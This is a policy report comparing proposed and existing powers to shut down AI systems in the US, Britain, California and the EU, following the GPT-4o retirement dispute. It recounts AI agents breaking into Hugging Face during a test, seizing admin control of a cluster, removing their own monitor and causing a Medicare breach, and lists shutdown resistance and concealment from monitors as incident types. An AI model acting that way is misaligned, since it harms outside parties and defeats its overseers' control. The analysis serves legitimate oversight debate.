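Many users objected to how OpenAI made the decision as well as to losing the model. In Wu's data, the most common demand was for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, slightly ahead of the demand to restore or keep access. Lai found that about half of the posts describing the change as "forced" or the like also used the language of rights, compared with 15 percent of the rest. Only 31 posts described the change that way, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it fits Wu's finding. Notice and an explanation might have reduced the anger in August.

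### What the case can predict about an emergency

OpenAI presented the retirement as an ordinary product decision and was able to wait six months, but someone shutting down a dangerous system may not have that much time.

Resistance to an emergency shutdown could be stronger. ChatGPT's users lost one model and immediately got another, which OpenAI considered better. An emergency shutdown might leave users without a replacement and affect people who depend on the system for much more than conversation.

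It could also be weaker, because in August OpenAI gave users no danger to weigh against their loss. Most people would probably give up a chatbot they liked if it were helping someone attack a hospital, but they would need to see that it was. OpenAI had a milder safety concern about GPT-4o, and listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. Some users found this kind of talk insulting. In Wu's data, about 13 percent of the posts that made a demand objected to negative portrayals of GPT-4o's users or their relationships with it, such as calling them addicted or delusional. OpenAI made matters worse by having GPT-4o write its own eulogy at GPT-5's launch. An OpenAI employee later posted that the model was "insufficiently aligned" and wrote, "I hope it dies soon."

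*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety problem. This can happen without the model planning to protect itself, because customers come to defend a product that a company has trained to be pleasant to talk to.

Besides protesting, some users were making their own substitutes for GPT-4o, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported days before the final retirement in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. They didn't have the model's weights, so they could only imitate it.

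The users' success in August also depended on OpenAI being free to reverse its decision. Anthropic did not have that freedom with Fable in June 2026, because it faced penalties if it restored users' access.

### Businesses and essential services

A company that has built a model into its work has a financial reason to oppose a shutdown, and developers already allow for this. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes temporary access to some older models, which gives organizations time to adapt their tools and finish projects. Wu notes that software engineers likewise recommend giving a warning, with information about alternatives, before removing a service that other programs rely on.

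An emergency shutdown skips the warning. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, therefore advises organizations to have a plan before one happens, since it could disrupt work around the world. At a minimum, a business would have to do in advance what it would otherwise do during the notice period:

- find out which of its processes use the model, including through other companies' software;
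- test a replacement, preferably from another developer;
- decide which work it can postpone and which its staff can do by hand.

A second model helps only if the shutdown doesn't affect it. An order covering every model above some level of ability could make both unavailable, and so could the failure of a cloud provider that hosts them. A business that has prepared for a shutdown has less reason to fight the order, so its plan makes the shutdown easier for everyone else.

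In essential services, the people who object may be right that a shutdown will hurt someone. Suppose a hospital uses a model to catch dangerous drug combinations and no longer employs enough pharmacists to check every prescription. If the model stops at noon, patients are at risk that afternoon. Whoever orders the shutdown must weigh a fairly certain harm to those patients against an uncertain and perhaps much larger harm to others if it keeps running.

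The GPT-4o case is not very useful here because few of its users depended on it in this way, though a few may have thought they did. One told OpenAI that the model had "saved me from anxiety and depression", and may have felt its withdrawal more like the end of a treatment than the loss of a product.

Exempting hospitals from a shutdown works only when the danger comes from other users. If the model itself is dangerous, an exemption leaves it running in a hospital. In *Can't we just unplug it?*, Sourbut suggests either avoiding dependence on powerful, unproven systems or planning how to relieve the harm when those systems have to be shut down. Avoiding dependence is safer but gives up the benefits in the meantime. Planning for a shutdown means paying for spare staff and older equipment that may never be needed, which hospitals under financial pressure will be tempted to cut.

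### Objections on the model's own behalf

Some people may oppose a shutdown because they think an AI system has interests. If it can suffer or value its existence, switching it off might wrong the system as well as its users. Sourbut predicted resistance both from emotionally dependent users and from "misplaced concern" for AI welfare. He thinks today's systems probably have no welfare that unplugging would harm, but adds that "nobody knows".

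It is hard to tell how common this view was among GPT-4o's defenders. In Wu's data, about 12 percent of the posts that made a demand concerned "rights and welfare", but that category combines the rights of humans with those of AI. Many users spoke of the model's "soul" or its death, which may have expressed a belief about GPT-4o or only their own grief.

The objection is much stronger against deleting a model than against stopping it, because a stopped model can run again if someone has kept its weights. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models about their preferences before retiring them, though it did not promise to act on the answers. OpenAI's notice about GPT-4o contains no promise to keep the weights.

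Such a promise should make shutdowns easier to accept. Someone unsure whether a model has interests can agree to stop it, because people can reconsider when they understand more. But the developer must guard the weights of a model it considered dangerous enough to stop.

### What Americans tell pollsters

GPT-4o's defenders wanted to keep an existing model running, while much of the wider American public wants developers to slow down or pause work on new ones.

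Politico polled more than 2,000 American adults in September 2026. Six in ten saw at least a moderate risk that AI will "someday destroy humanity", according to *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 48 percent agreed that AI is now advanced enough that "we should outright pause development", in Landymore's paraphrase of the question. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 58 percent agreed and 28 percent wanted to keep building powerful AI for its potential benefits. Among Trump voters, the figures were 44 percent and 40 percent.

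Support for a pause may depend on what people think they would lose by it. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. In *Will AI harm humans?*, CBS News says its September poll showed that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

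Pollsters seem not to have asked who should be able to shut down a running system. The closest result is in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), a Semafor report on a survey of 1,502 registered voters. Voters of both parties thought the American public should decide the future of AI, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley. The survey was for a new organization founded by Alex Bores, whom the AI industry had opposed when he ran for Congress. The result is unsurprising given those two choices, and it doesn't show whether voters would want the public to act through the president, a regulator, a court or a vote.

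Americans may not trust whoever is responsible for keeping AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, in which about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But 67 percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

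Public opinion is too slow to stop an agent in the middle of an attack. But if politicians think voters care enough, public opinion can help decide in advance who gets the power to stop an agent and under what rules. The voters in Bores's survey ranked AI last among 13 issues.

### Asking a court to stop development

On November 12, 2026, the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that they want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to bar AI systems from researching such systems on their own. If that description is right, the companies could keep running today's models even if the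 nonprofits won everything they asked for.

The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices the nonprofits call unlawful include using AI systems to improve AI systems and developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. It also reports that no defendant had responded by the following day.

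In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), nonprofits conclude that "Defendants must be stopped," and much of their evidence comes from the companies themselves. The complaint opens with OpenAI's agents breaking out in July, then quotes the defendants' warnings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Anthropic has also told investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

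These statements make it hard for the companies to argue that the danger is imaginary. They don't establish that building the systems is illegal, and a judge might well think a decision of this size belongs to Congress or the state legislature. The suit also gives executives a reason to be less candid about risks, which would leave the public less informed.

Unlike GPT-4o's users, a court can order a company to comply and punish it for refusing. It could also hear evidence from both sides and publish its reasons, which Lutnick did not do in June. But a lawsuit can take years, and the nonprofits are asking the court to stop systems that the companies may finish long before it rules.

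## The AI Kill Switch Act: a proposed shutdown power for the US government

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill now before Congress, would let one official order a developer to shut down a model immediately, whereas a lawsuit can take years. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to that attack and to the awkward use of export law against Anthropic in June, though as written it might not have applied to either case.

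### Which companies and systems it covers

The bill, H.R. 9917, covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The bill applies to a company if it runs such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers the system to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or noncommercial use are exempt.

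The bill could apply to a large deployer as well as the developer because of its clause about products. If a software company earned $600 million a year from a hospital assistant that runs on Claude, the government might be able to give orders to both that company and Anthropic. The bill would not let it give orders to the electric utility.

The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so a new company could launch a dangerous model in January 2027 and not be covered by the law until January 2028. An established developer would probably get no such grace period for a new model, because its older models would already have brought it under the law.

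The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would revise these definitions within 90 days and then every year. It would have to consider what the systems can do and how developers release their weights. Lieu has said the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, because developers cannot fix the copies other people have downloaded and changed (*‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

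### From throttling to shutdown

Every covered company would have to be able to stop running its model, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down completely.

When CISA writes the detailed rules, it would also have to consider milder measures. A company might *throttle* a model by slowing its responses or limiting its users or computing power. It might disable one capability, suspend the model temporarily, or move the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Suppose a model that banks use for programming starts giving itself hidden access to their systems. The developer could remove its ability to change files but let it keep answering questions, while the banks go back to last year's version.

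Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, describes the principle as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do." The bill's text is weaker. It requires CISA only to consider milder measures, and an emergency order has to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. An official who thought a full shutdown was proportionate could order one without trying a milder measure first.

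### What counts as an incident

The government could issue an emergency order only after determining that a *covered incident* had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
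- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss of control. Examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission, and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

None of these counts during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws.

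Only the second kind requires a minimum amount of harm, so the case of the OpenAI agent that removed its own monitor in October would probably qualify. The government could then consider restricting a model with a huge number of users.

However, the government could issue an emergency order only after an incident had happened, not on a warning alone. Yet Lieu writes that it could stop a model that "poses a catastrophic risk", and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, speaks of a "credible risk". The bill does use the phrase "credible risk", but to describe what companies' shutdown systems should be able to handle.

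### Who gives the order, and when it ends

The secretary of homeland security would decide whether to order a shutdown, acting through CISA's director and in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary would not need their approval or a court's, and would not have to hear from the company or its users first.

The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and activity records, and tell users how the order affected them. The department would then verify that the company had complied and report to Congress on the incident and the measures it had ordered. The bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require the department to publish its reasons.

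An order would have no end date, and the bill sets no conditions for lifting one. It therefore leaves open who may return a system to service and on what evidence, a question Perez also found unanswered in AI laws and company policies.

The company could contest the order, but the model would stay off in the meantime. The company would have 48 hours after the order to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. After declining to suspend the Pentagon's label for Anthropic, the same court took about five months to rule on it.

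These rights belong only to the company. Customers would have to find another legal route, as Legion LegalTech did when it sued over the June order.

After a hearing, a company could owe up to $2 million a day for lacking the required shutdown capability, and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine is about a ninth of what Anthropic earned per day in the third quarter, so a company might find it cheaper to pay than to comply. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the law, which is probably the stronger threat because a company that defied the court would risk being held in contempt.

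### The testing exemption and the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a hacking test, so the attack seems to fall squarely within the exemption. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion article against the bill, argues that the exemption excludes "the exact scenarios" that prompted the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also notes that the attack began inside a test. The article adds that the model was unreleased, and it interprets the bill as covering systems offered to third parties.

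The government could answer both points. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. The requirement to offer a system to third parties is in the definition of a covered company, not the definition of a covered system, so OpenAI's unreleased model could still be a covered system if it had cost enough to develop. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the whole run was a structured test, including the part that went wrong.

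The definition of loss of control is also difficult to apply because it requires a goal that the developer did not intend. Lieu says the model was "just trying to finish its homework." By that account, OpenAI intended the goal but objected to the means. A court might decide that breaking into another company was a goal in itself, or that the agents had disobeyed instructions in a "high-stakes context". Still, the bill would be clearer if it mentioned unauthorized intrusions.

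Some exemption for testing is reasonable because developers need to provoke bad behavior to find it, and they would test less if every bad result could get their model shut down. The exemption could end once a system affects anyone outside the test. That limit would matter beyond OpenAI, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models broke into outside systems during security tests.

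Even without the exemption, a shutdown power would not have stopped the July attack sooner. The government would have needed to know whose agents were responsible, and nobody outside OpenAI could have told it before July 20, a day after OpenAI began stopping them. The bill's reporting deadline would not have helped either, because it would have given OpenAI 15 days after learning of the incident to report it, and OpenAI disclosed it publicly the next day.

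The reporting duty might have made more difference after the Medicare breach in June. The agent was doing assigned research, so the testing exemption probably would not have applied. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12. If the breach counted as a covered incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by August 27, two weeks before it told the Australians. But the report would have gone to the Department of Homeland Security, and the bill would not have required the department to pass it on to Australia.

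### Would the June order have met the standard?

The Act probably would not have applied to Fable, which was doing what Amazon's researchers asked. It had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from a monitor or caused any known deaths. The government could have argued that Fable was pursuing a goal Anthropic did not intend, but by that reading every successful jailbreak would be a "loss of control". Amazon's work might also have counted as red-teaming.

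The bill is mainly about AI systems that act against people's wishes, which is awkward for the sponsors because they promised in their announcement to deal with deployed models that have "insufficient guardrails." If a criminal used a jailbroken model in an attack, the government could order a shutdown under the second kind of incident, but only once 10 people had died or the damage had reached $100 million.

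Requiring the government to wait for an incident would have prevented what looks like a false alarm in June, but it would also stop the government from acting on a correct warning. A compromise might allow a short suspension based on a credible risk, with an outside review before anyone could extend it.

Lieu argues that the June order proves the need for the bill, because Washington had to improvise with a "blunt trade instrument" that offered nothing between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. This is a strong argument for a law with graduated measures. But H.R. 9917 leaves export law unchanged, so a future administration that could not show a covered incident could still send a letter like Lutnick's.

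### Where the bill stands, and its rivals

The bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. On November 18, House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair, their party's fourth-highest post in the House. He wants to pass the bill in the "lame duck" session before the new Congress begins in January. If it doesn't pass by then, someone will have to introduce it again.

Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, concerns oversight of frontier models and how far federal rules should override state laws. Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, at first proposed to bar states from adding obligations on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. According to a summary that Trahan published on November 19, the bill would instead let states keep stricter laws. Lieu opposes federal standards that states cannot exceed.

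Other members of Congress have proposed kill switches. Feldgoise and colleagues list a Senate bill, S. 5417, and one from Representative Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican. They note that some of the proposals would let officials order a shutdown, in addition to requiring a switch.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but would let the developer decide when to use it. On September 16, Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the subject first, and Kennedy replied that another study would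 only cause delay.

Kennedy's approach keeps the government from misusing the switch, but it gives the decision to the company, which loses the most from a shutdown. It would help if a company wanted to stop its model and couldn't, but not if the company preferred to wait.

Lieu cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut down their systems. Kennedy's bill and Lieu's would satisfy those voters equally well, so the result does not show that they want the homeland security secretary to order a shutdown.

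### Objections and replies

CyberScoop's article compares a mandatory kill switch to the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993. The chip encrypted voice and data communications but had a built-in way for the government to read them. In 1994 researchers found a flaw that let unauthorized people exploit the same feature. The article argues that a kill switch is also a deliberate weakness that attackers could use to disable AI systems that banks, power grids and water systems rely on.

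The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weaker than it looks, as the article partly concedes. The Clipper Chip risked exposing secrets, but the risk here is an interrupted service. H.R. 9917 also gives the government no direct connection to the switch, so the government would send an order and the company would carry it out, as Anthropic did in June with controls it already had. The danger is more serious if companies respond to the law by replacing a process that required several people with a single, very fast switch. They would then need to verify each order and perhaps require two employees to approve it, which would slow the shutdown somewhat.

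The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) dismisses as science fiction the idea that a rogue AI could change the passwords on its own servers and lock out the people trying to stop it. Part of that scenario has become more plausible since July, when agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI could still stop them, but the incident is a reason to test whether a company's kill switch works when an agent already has access to the company's systems.

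The condition for using the power is also hard to pin down. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier argue that lawmakers want kill switches but leave it "dangerously unclear" who activates the switch, what it shuts off, and when using it is justified. H.R. 9917 lets the homeland security secretary shut off anything from one account to a whole system. Klaassen and Frazier's criticism applies best to the question of when a shutdown is justified, since an unintended goal could be anything from a small workaround to an attempt to take over a power station.

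A minimum level of harm or danger for all four kinds of incident would make the power more predictable without limiting it much in a real emergency. A defender of the bill can reply that nobody can list every future failure in advance, and that the proportionality requirement should rule out a shutdown over a trivial one. But that safeguard depends heavily on how proportionality is interpreted, which the secretary would decide first and a court perhaps months later.

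CyberScoop's article also correctly calls revenue and computing cost poor measures of how dangerous an agent is. A company could train a capable hacking model for $90 million, or spend far more on a harmless one. But with these measures, a company can work out beforehand whether the law applies to it, and small firms escape the expense. The measures also limit the problem Paul raised against Kennedy's bill when he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, since a doctor's office would not come near $500 million in revenue. CISA could use its yearly revisions to bring in cheaper but more dangerous systems, but that would give the agency more of the discretion the article objects to.

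A president could use the power against a company he disliked. Judge Lin found that the government had already unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Consultation offers little protection, because the president appoints the homeland security secretary and both officials whom the secretary must consult. A company could also lose most of its customers before it won in court.

The best reply is that the government has already taken models offline without this law, and that H.R. 9917 would at least require it to identify an incident, report to Congress and defend its order in court. This reply is less convincing because the bill would leave the government's existing powers in place, so an administration could choose whichever law made its case easiest. An order that expired after a week or two unless an independent body renewed it would be harder to abuse, and would still let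 the government stop a system quickly.

Foreign customers have the same worry about Washington. CyberScoop's article asks which foreign government would want American AI agents that their developers must be able to switch off remotely. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to counter talk of an American "kill switch". The report appeared the day before Lieu and Moran introduced a bill with that name. A law with known conditions should be less alarming than an unexplained letter, but foreign governments would still have no say in the decision.

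Finally, a sudden shutdown can hurt people who depend on the system. The bill would require CISA, when it writes its rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and ways of moving users to a backup. These provisions concern what companies must be able to do. An order from the secretary must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill does not require the secretary to weigh the harm that the shutdown would cause, for instance to patients in a hospital that relies on the model.

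## Shutdown powers in Britain, California and the European Union

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the decision to a cabinet secretary in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Britain and the European Union mostly deal with companies and servers located elsewhere, and California has the companies but is only a state. A British proposal would let a minister shut down data centers and widely used AI systems. California's governor wants the state to be able to give orders to developers. The EU controls whether a developer may offer its model on the European market, and this is the only one of the four powers that is already law.

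### Britain: an order to a data center

The British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the rules for protecting the computer networks behind essential services. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, proposed adding a "last-resort" shutdown power to the bill. UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026) lists 11 co-sponsors, including Conservatives and a member of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru. ControlAI says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with Sobel on the proposal.

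In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones took up the idea with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding. Their version, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), puts duties on companies that deploy AI systems on a large scale as well as on data center operators, the only group Sobel's version covered.

Under both versions of the amendment, regulations "may" give a minister the power but don't have to, so a government that disliked the idea could let the amendment pass and never write the regulations.

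If a government did write them, a secretary of state could order the shutdown of a data center, or of an AI system available to many people in Britain or to essential services. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

- something has compromised an important computer network;
- the use or operation of an AI system caused this or contributed to it;
- the result could well be a catastrophe, such as large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

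If agents got into an electricity company's network and started locking out its engineers, the minister could act before anyone lost power. Amazon's report on Fable would probably not have been enough, because it described a technique rather than an attack on anyone's network.

Within seven days of giving an order, the minister would have to send Parliament a report with the reasons and try to arrange a debate in both houses. H.R. 9917 has no such deadline.

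The regulations would also have to require operators and AI providers to install any equipment they need to obey an order, set up a secure channel to the minister, and hold regular emergency exercises. The amendment does not specify how realistic the exercises must be. ControlAI has separately suggested turning off all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, and compares this to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which operators test every hour. A real outage would show whether a hospital's backup works, which a rehearsal on paper cannot do. But five minutes is too short to show how the hospital would cope for three weeks, roughly as long as Fable was offline.

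Before restarting, a company would have to report on the incident and take measures to prevent another. This partly fills the gap that Perez found in existing laws, though the amendment doesn't name anyone to judge whether the measures are good enough.

Failing to make the preparations, or restarting without the required review, would be an offense punishable by up to two years in prison. Somewhat strangely, the amendment creates no separate offense of ignoring the shutdown order. Instead, the regulations could let the minister or a designated person close premises and turn systems off directly if they reasonably believed that a company was committing one of these offenses or was about to. The company would then receive written reasons and could go to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, or order compensation.

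This right to go to court seems to apply to the direct intervention and not to the original order, although a wrong cross-reference in the Lords version makes it hard to be sure. A company could presumably challenge the order by judicial review, as it can other ministerial decisions. The amendment gives no similar right to the data center's other customers, who would also lose their servers even though they may have no connection with AI.

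Clement-Jones has also proposed letting the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, set standards for frontier systems, inspect them, and require companies to suspend any that fail. Technical specialists would then make the decision, and they could act on a system's capabilities before it had compromised anything.

### Why the British government said no

The Cabinet Office said on September 11, 2026 that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), citing the BBC, explains that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same model were available or developed elsewhere.

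Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has long warned about advanced AI, sympathized with the decision. According to Monitor's Slovenian report *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), he thinks a switch held by one country would be largely ineffective unless AI companies and infrastructure owners took part. Parliament had not yet voted on the switch, despite the article's headline that it had rejected it.

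The argument is strong for a country that doesn't host the models. If an American company's agent attacks a British hospital from servers in Virginia, closing data centers near London leaves the agent running. The minister could order the company to stop, but would need leverage, such as the company's British offices or revenue. Otherwise Britain could only try to block the agent, which Hugging Face found hard to do in July. Britain would also lose the model's benefits while remaining exposed to whatever the model did abroad.

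But a local switch would still be useful in two situations. Some AI systems run on British servers, where they could be shut down directly. And a British water company may have given a foreign model access to its controls, in which case cutting that access removes the danger to the water supply, even though the model keeps running for everyone else. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Clement-Jones defends the amendment on similar grounds, calling it a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it reaches critical infrastructure. The government's reply is a stronger objection to the claim that Britain could stop dangerous AI in general than to the amendment, which allows the power to be used only after a network has been compromised.

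The government was open to some new powers. The bill already has a clause on national security directions to the companies it regulates. In February, the Liberal Democrat David Chadwick tried to add a power to make those companies "remove, disable or modify" hardware or software (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 43*, 2026). In October, the government introduced its own clause, which would reach AI companies anywhere in the world. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect the companies and test their products. That is at least consistent with what the Cabinet Office said in September. A power that applied only within Britain would be of little use if the models were abroad. Whether an American company would comply depends on how much it wants to keep doing business in Britain.

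### California: from a developer's switch to a state order

California first considered a shutdown requirement in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping a model's training, the model itself and any modified versions, as long as the developer controlled them. The requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. Developers would also have had to describe in advance when they would carry out a shutdown.

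California's SB 1047 would have left the decision to shut down a model to its developer. According to the California Legislature's digest, the bill would have let the attorney general sue companies that broke the rules and would have created a Board of Frontier Models, but it would not have given any official an emergency power to order a shutdown.

OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face criticized the bill. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) quotes the complaint that it contained "technically infeasible requirements". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, as quoted in R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction*, he objected to applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of AI systems and asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". The same day, he announced that experts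 would help the state develop workable safeguards (Governor of California, 2024). Their report, published in June 2025, did not mention a kill switch.

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, but they must notify law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat (California Legislature, 2025). They must also give the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties. Under SB 53, California officials must therefore be told about some dangerous systems but have no power to stop them. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may not learn about them.

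Newsom returned to the kill switch on September 18, 2026, after the disclosures about escaped agents. Many headlines suggested that he had ordered one. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, sets out what the executive order required. Two state bodies, the Government Operations Agency and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, had until November 16 to recommend:

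- changes in state law to require outside evaluation of AI models;
- a way to have someone independent verify the safety frameworks that developers publish;
- a way to require a kill switch;
- wider incident reporting, to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

The order also told agencies to speed up their work on two recent laws on AI auditors. It required nothing of OpenAI, Anthropic or any other developer. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reported that the order only asked experts to consider the shutoff.

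The resulting recommendations came out on November 18 and went further than SB 1047. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), companies would need verified shutdown procedures for their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors, which would be a form of pause.

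Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the state's power would apply only when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The developer, which knows its system best, would get the first chance to act. But a company may refuse because it honestly disagrees about the danger, as Anthropic did over Fable, and then someone has to judge the evidence quickly. California would have independent auditors test models from training onward, so that the state need not rely on the developer or on a rival's report.

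That depends on the auditors being independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories because the auditors want to keep working with them. The experts suggest that officials consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. They would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. If the rule had covered the Medicare breach, California would have known about it by mid-August.

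None of this is law yet. State legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly after taking office in January. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has already sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, in the same week as the recommendations.

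California has leverage that Britain lacks because the people who run the most capable models work there. An engineer in San Francisco can take a model offline in data centers all over the world, so a state order could have worldwide effects. That reach would also make the order easy to challenge. A company would probably argue in court that one state was regulating the whole country's commerce, and Congress could override the law. A British hospital that used the model would have even less say in a decision made in Sacramento than in one made in Washington.

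### The European Union: losing the right to sell

The EU's AI Act treats a dangerous model much as European law treats a dangerous product. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, cover the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 93, the main provision on stopping such a model, lets the European Commission request that the developer restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that doesn't comply with the request.

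Four other articles describe how a case might get that far:

1. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission's AI Office an alert about a model that seems to pose a concrete risk at EU level.
2. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the developer.
3. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can do so if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a *systemic risk*, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. The Commission can require access to the model and even its source code.
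4. Under Article 94, the developer has procedural rights borrowed from EU product law. It must normally have at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, unless the matter is too urgent.

The Commission may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any promises the developer offers binding. Not all of these steps are compulsory. Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious concern. A restriction or withdrawal has no such condition and need only be "necessary and appropriate". On paper, the Commission could therefore take the more drastic step with less preparation, though a court would probably ask why a milder measure was not enough.

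Even a fast case would be slow compared with the incidents of 2026. Ten working days is two weeks, and the agents were inside Hugging Face for about three days. The urgency exception helps, but the procedure is better suited to taking an unsafe model off the market than to stopping an agent during an attack.

Developers have had to follow the Act's rules for new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. The Commission could not enforce those rules until August 2, 2026, when it gained the powers to demand information, evaluate models, restrict them and impose fines. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

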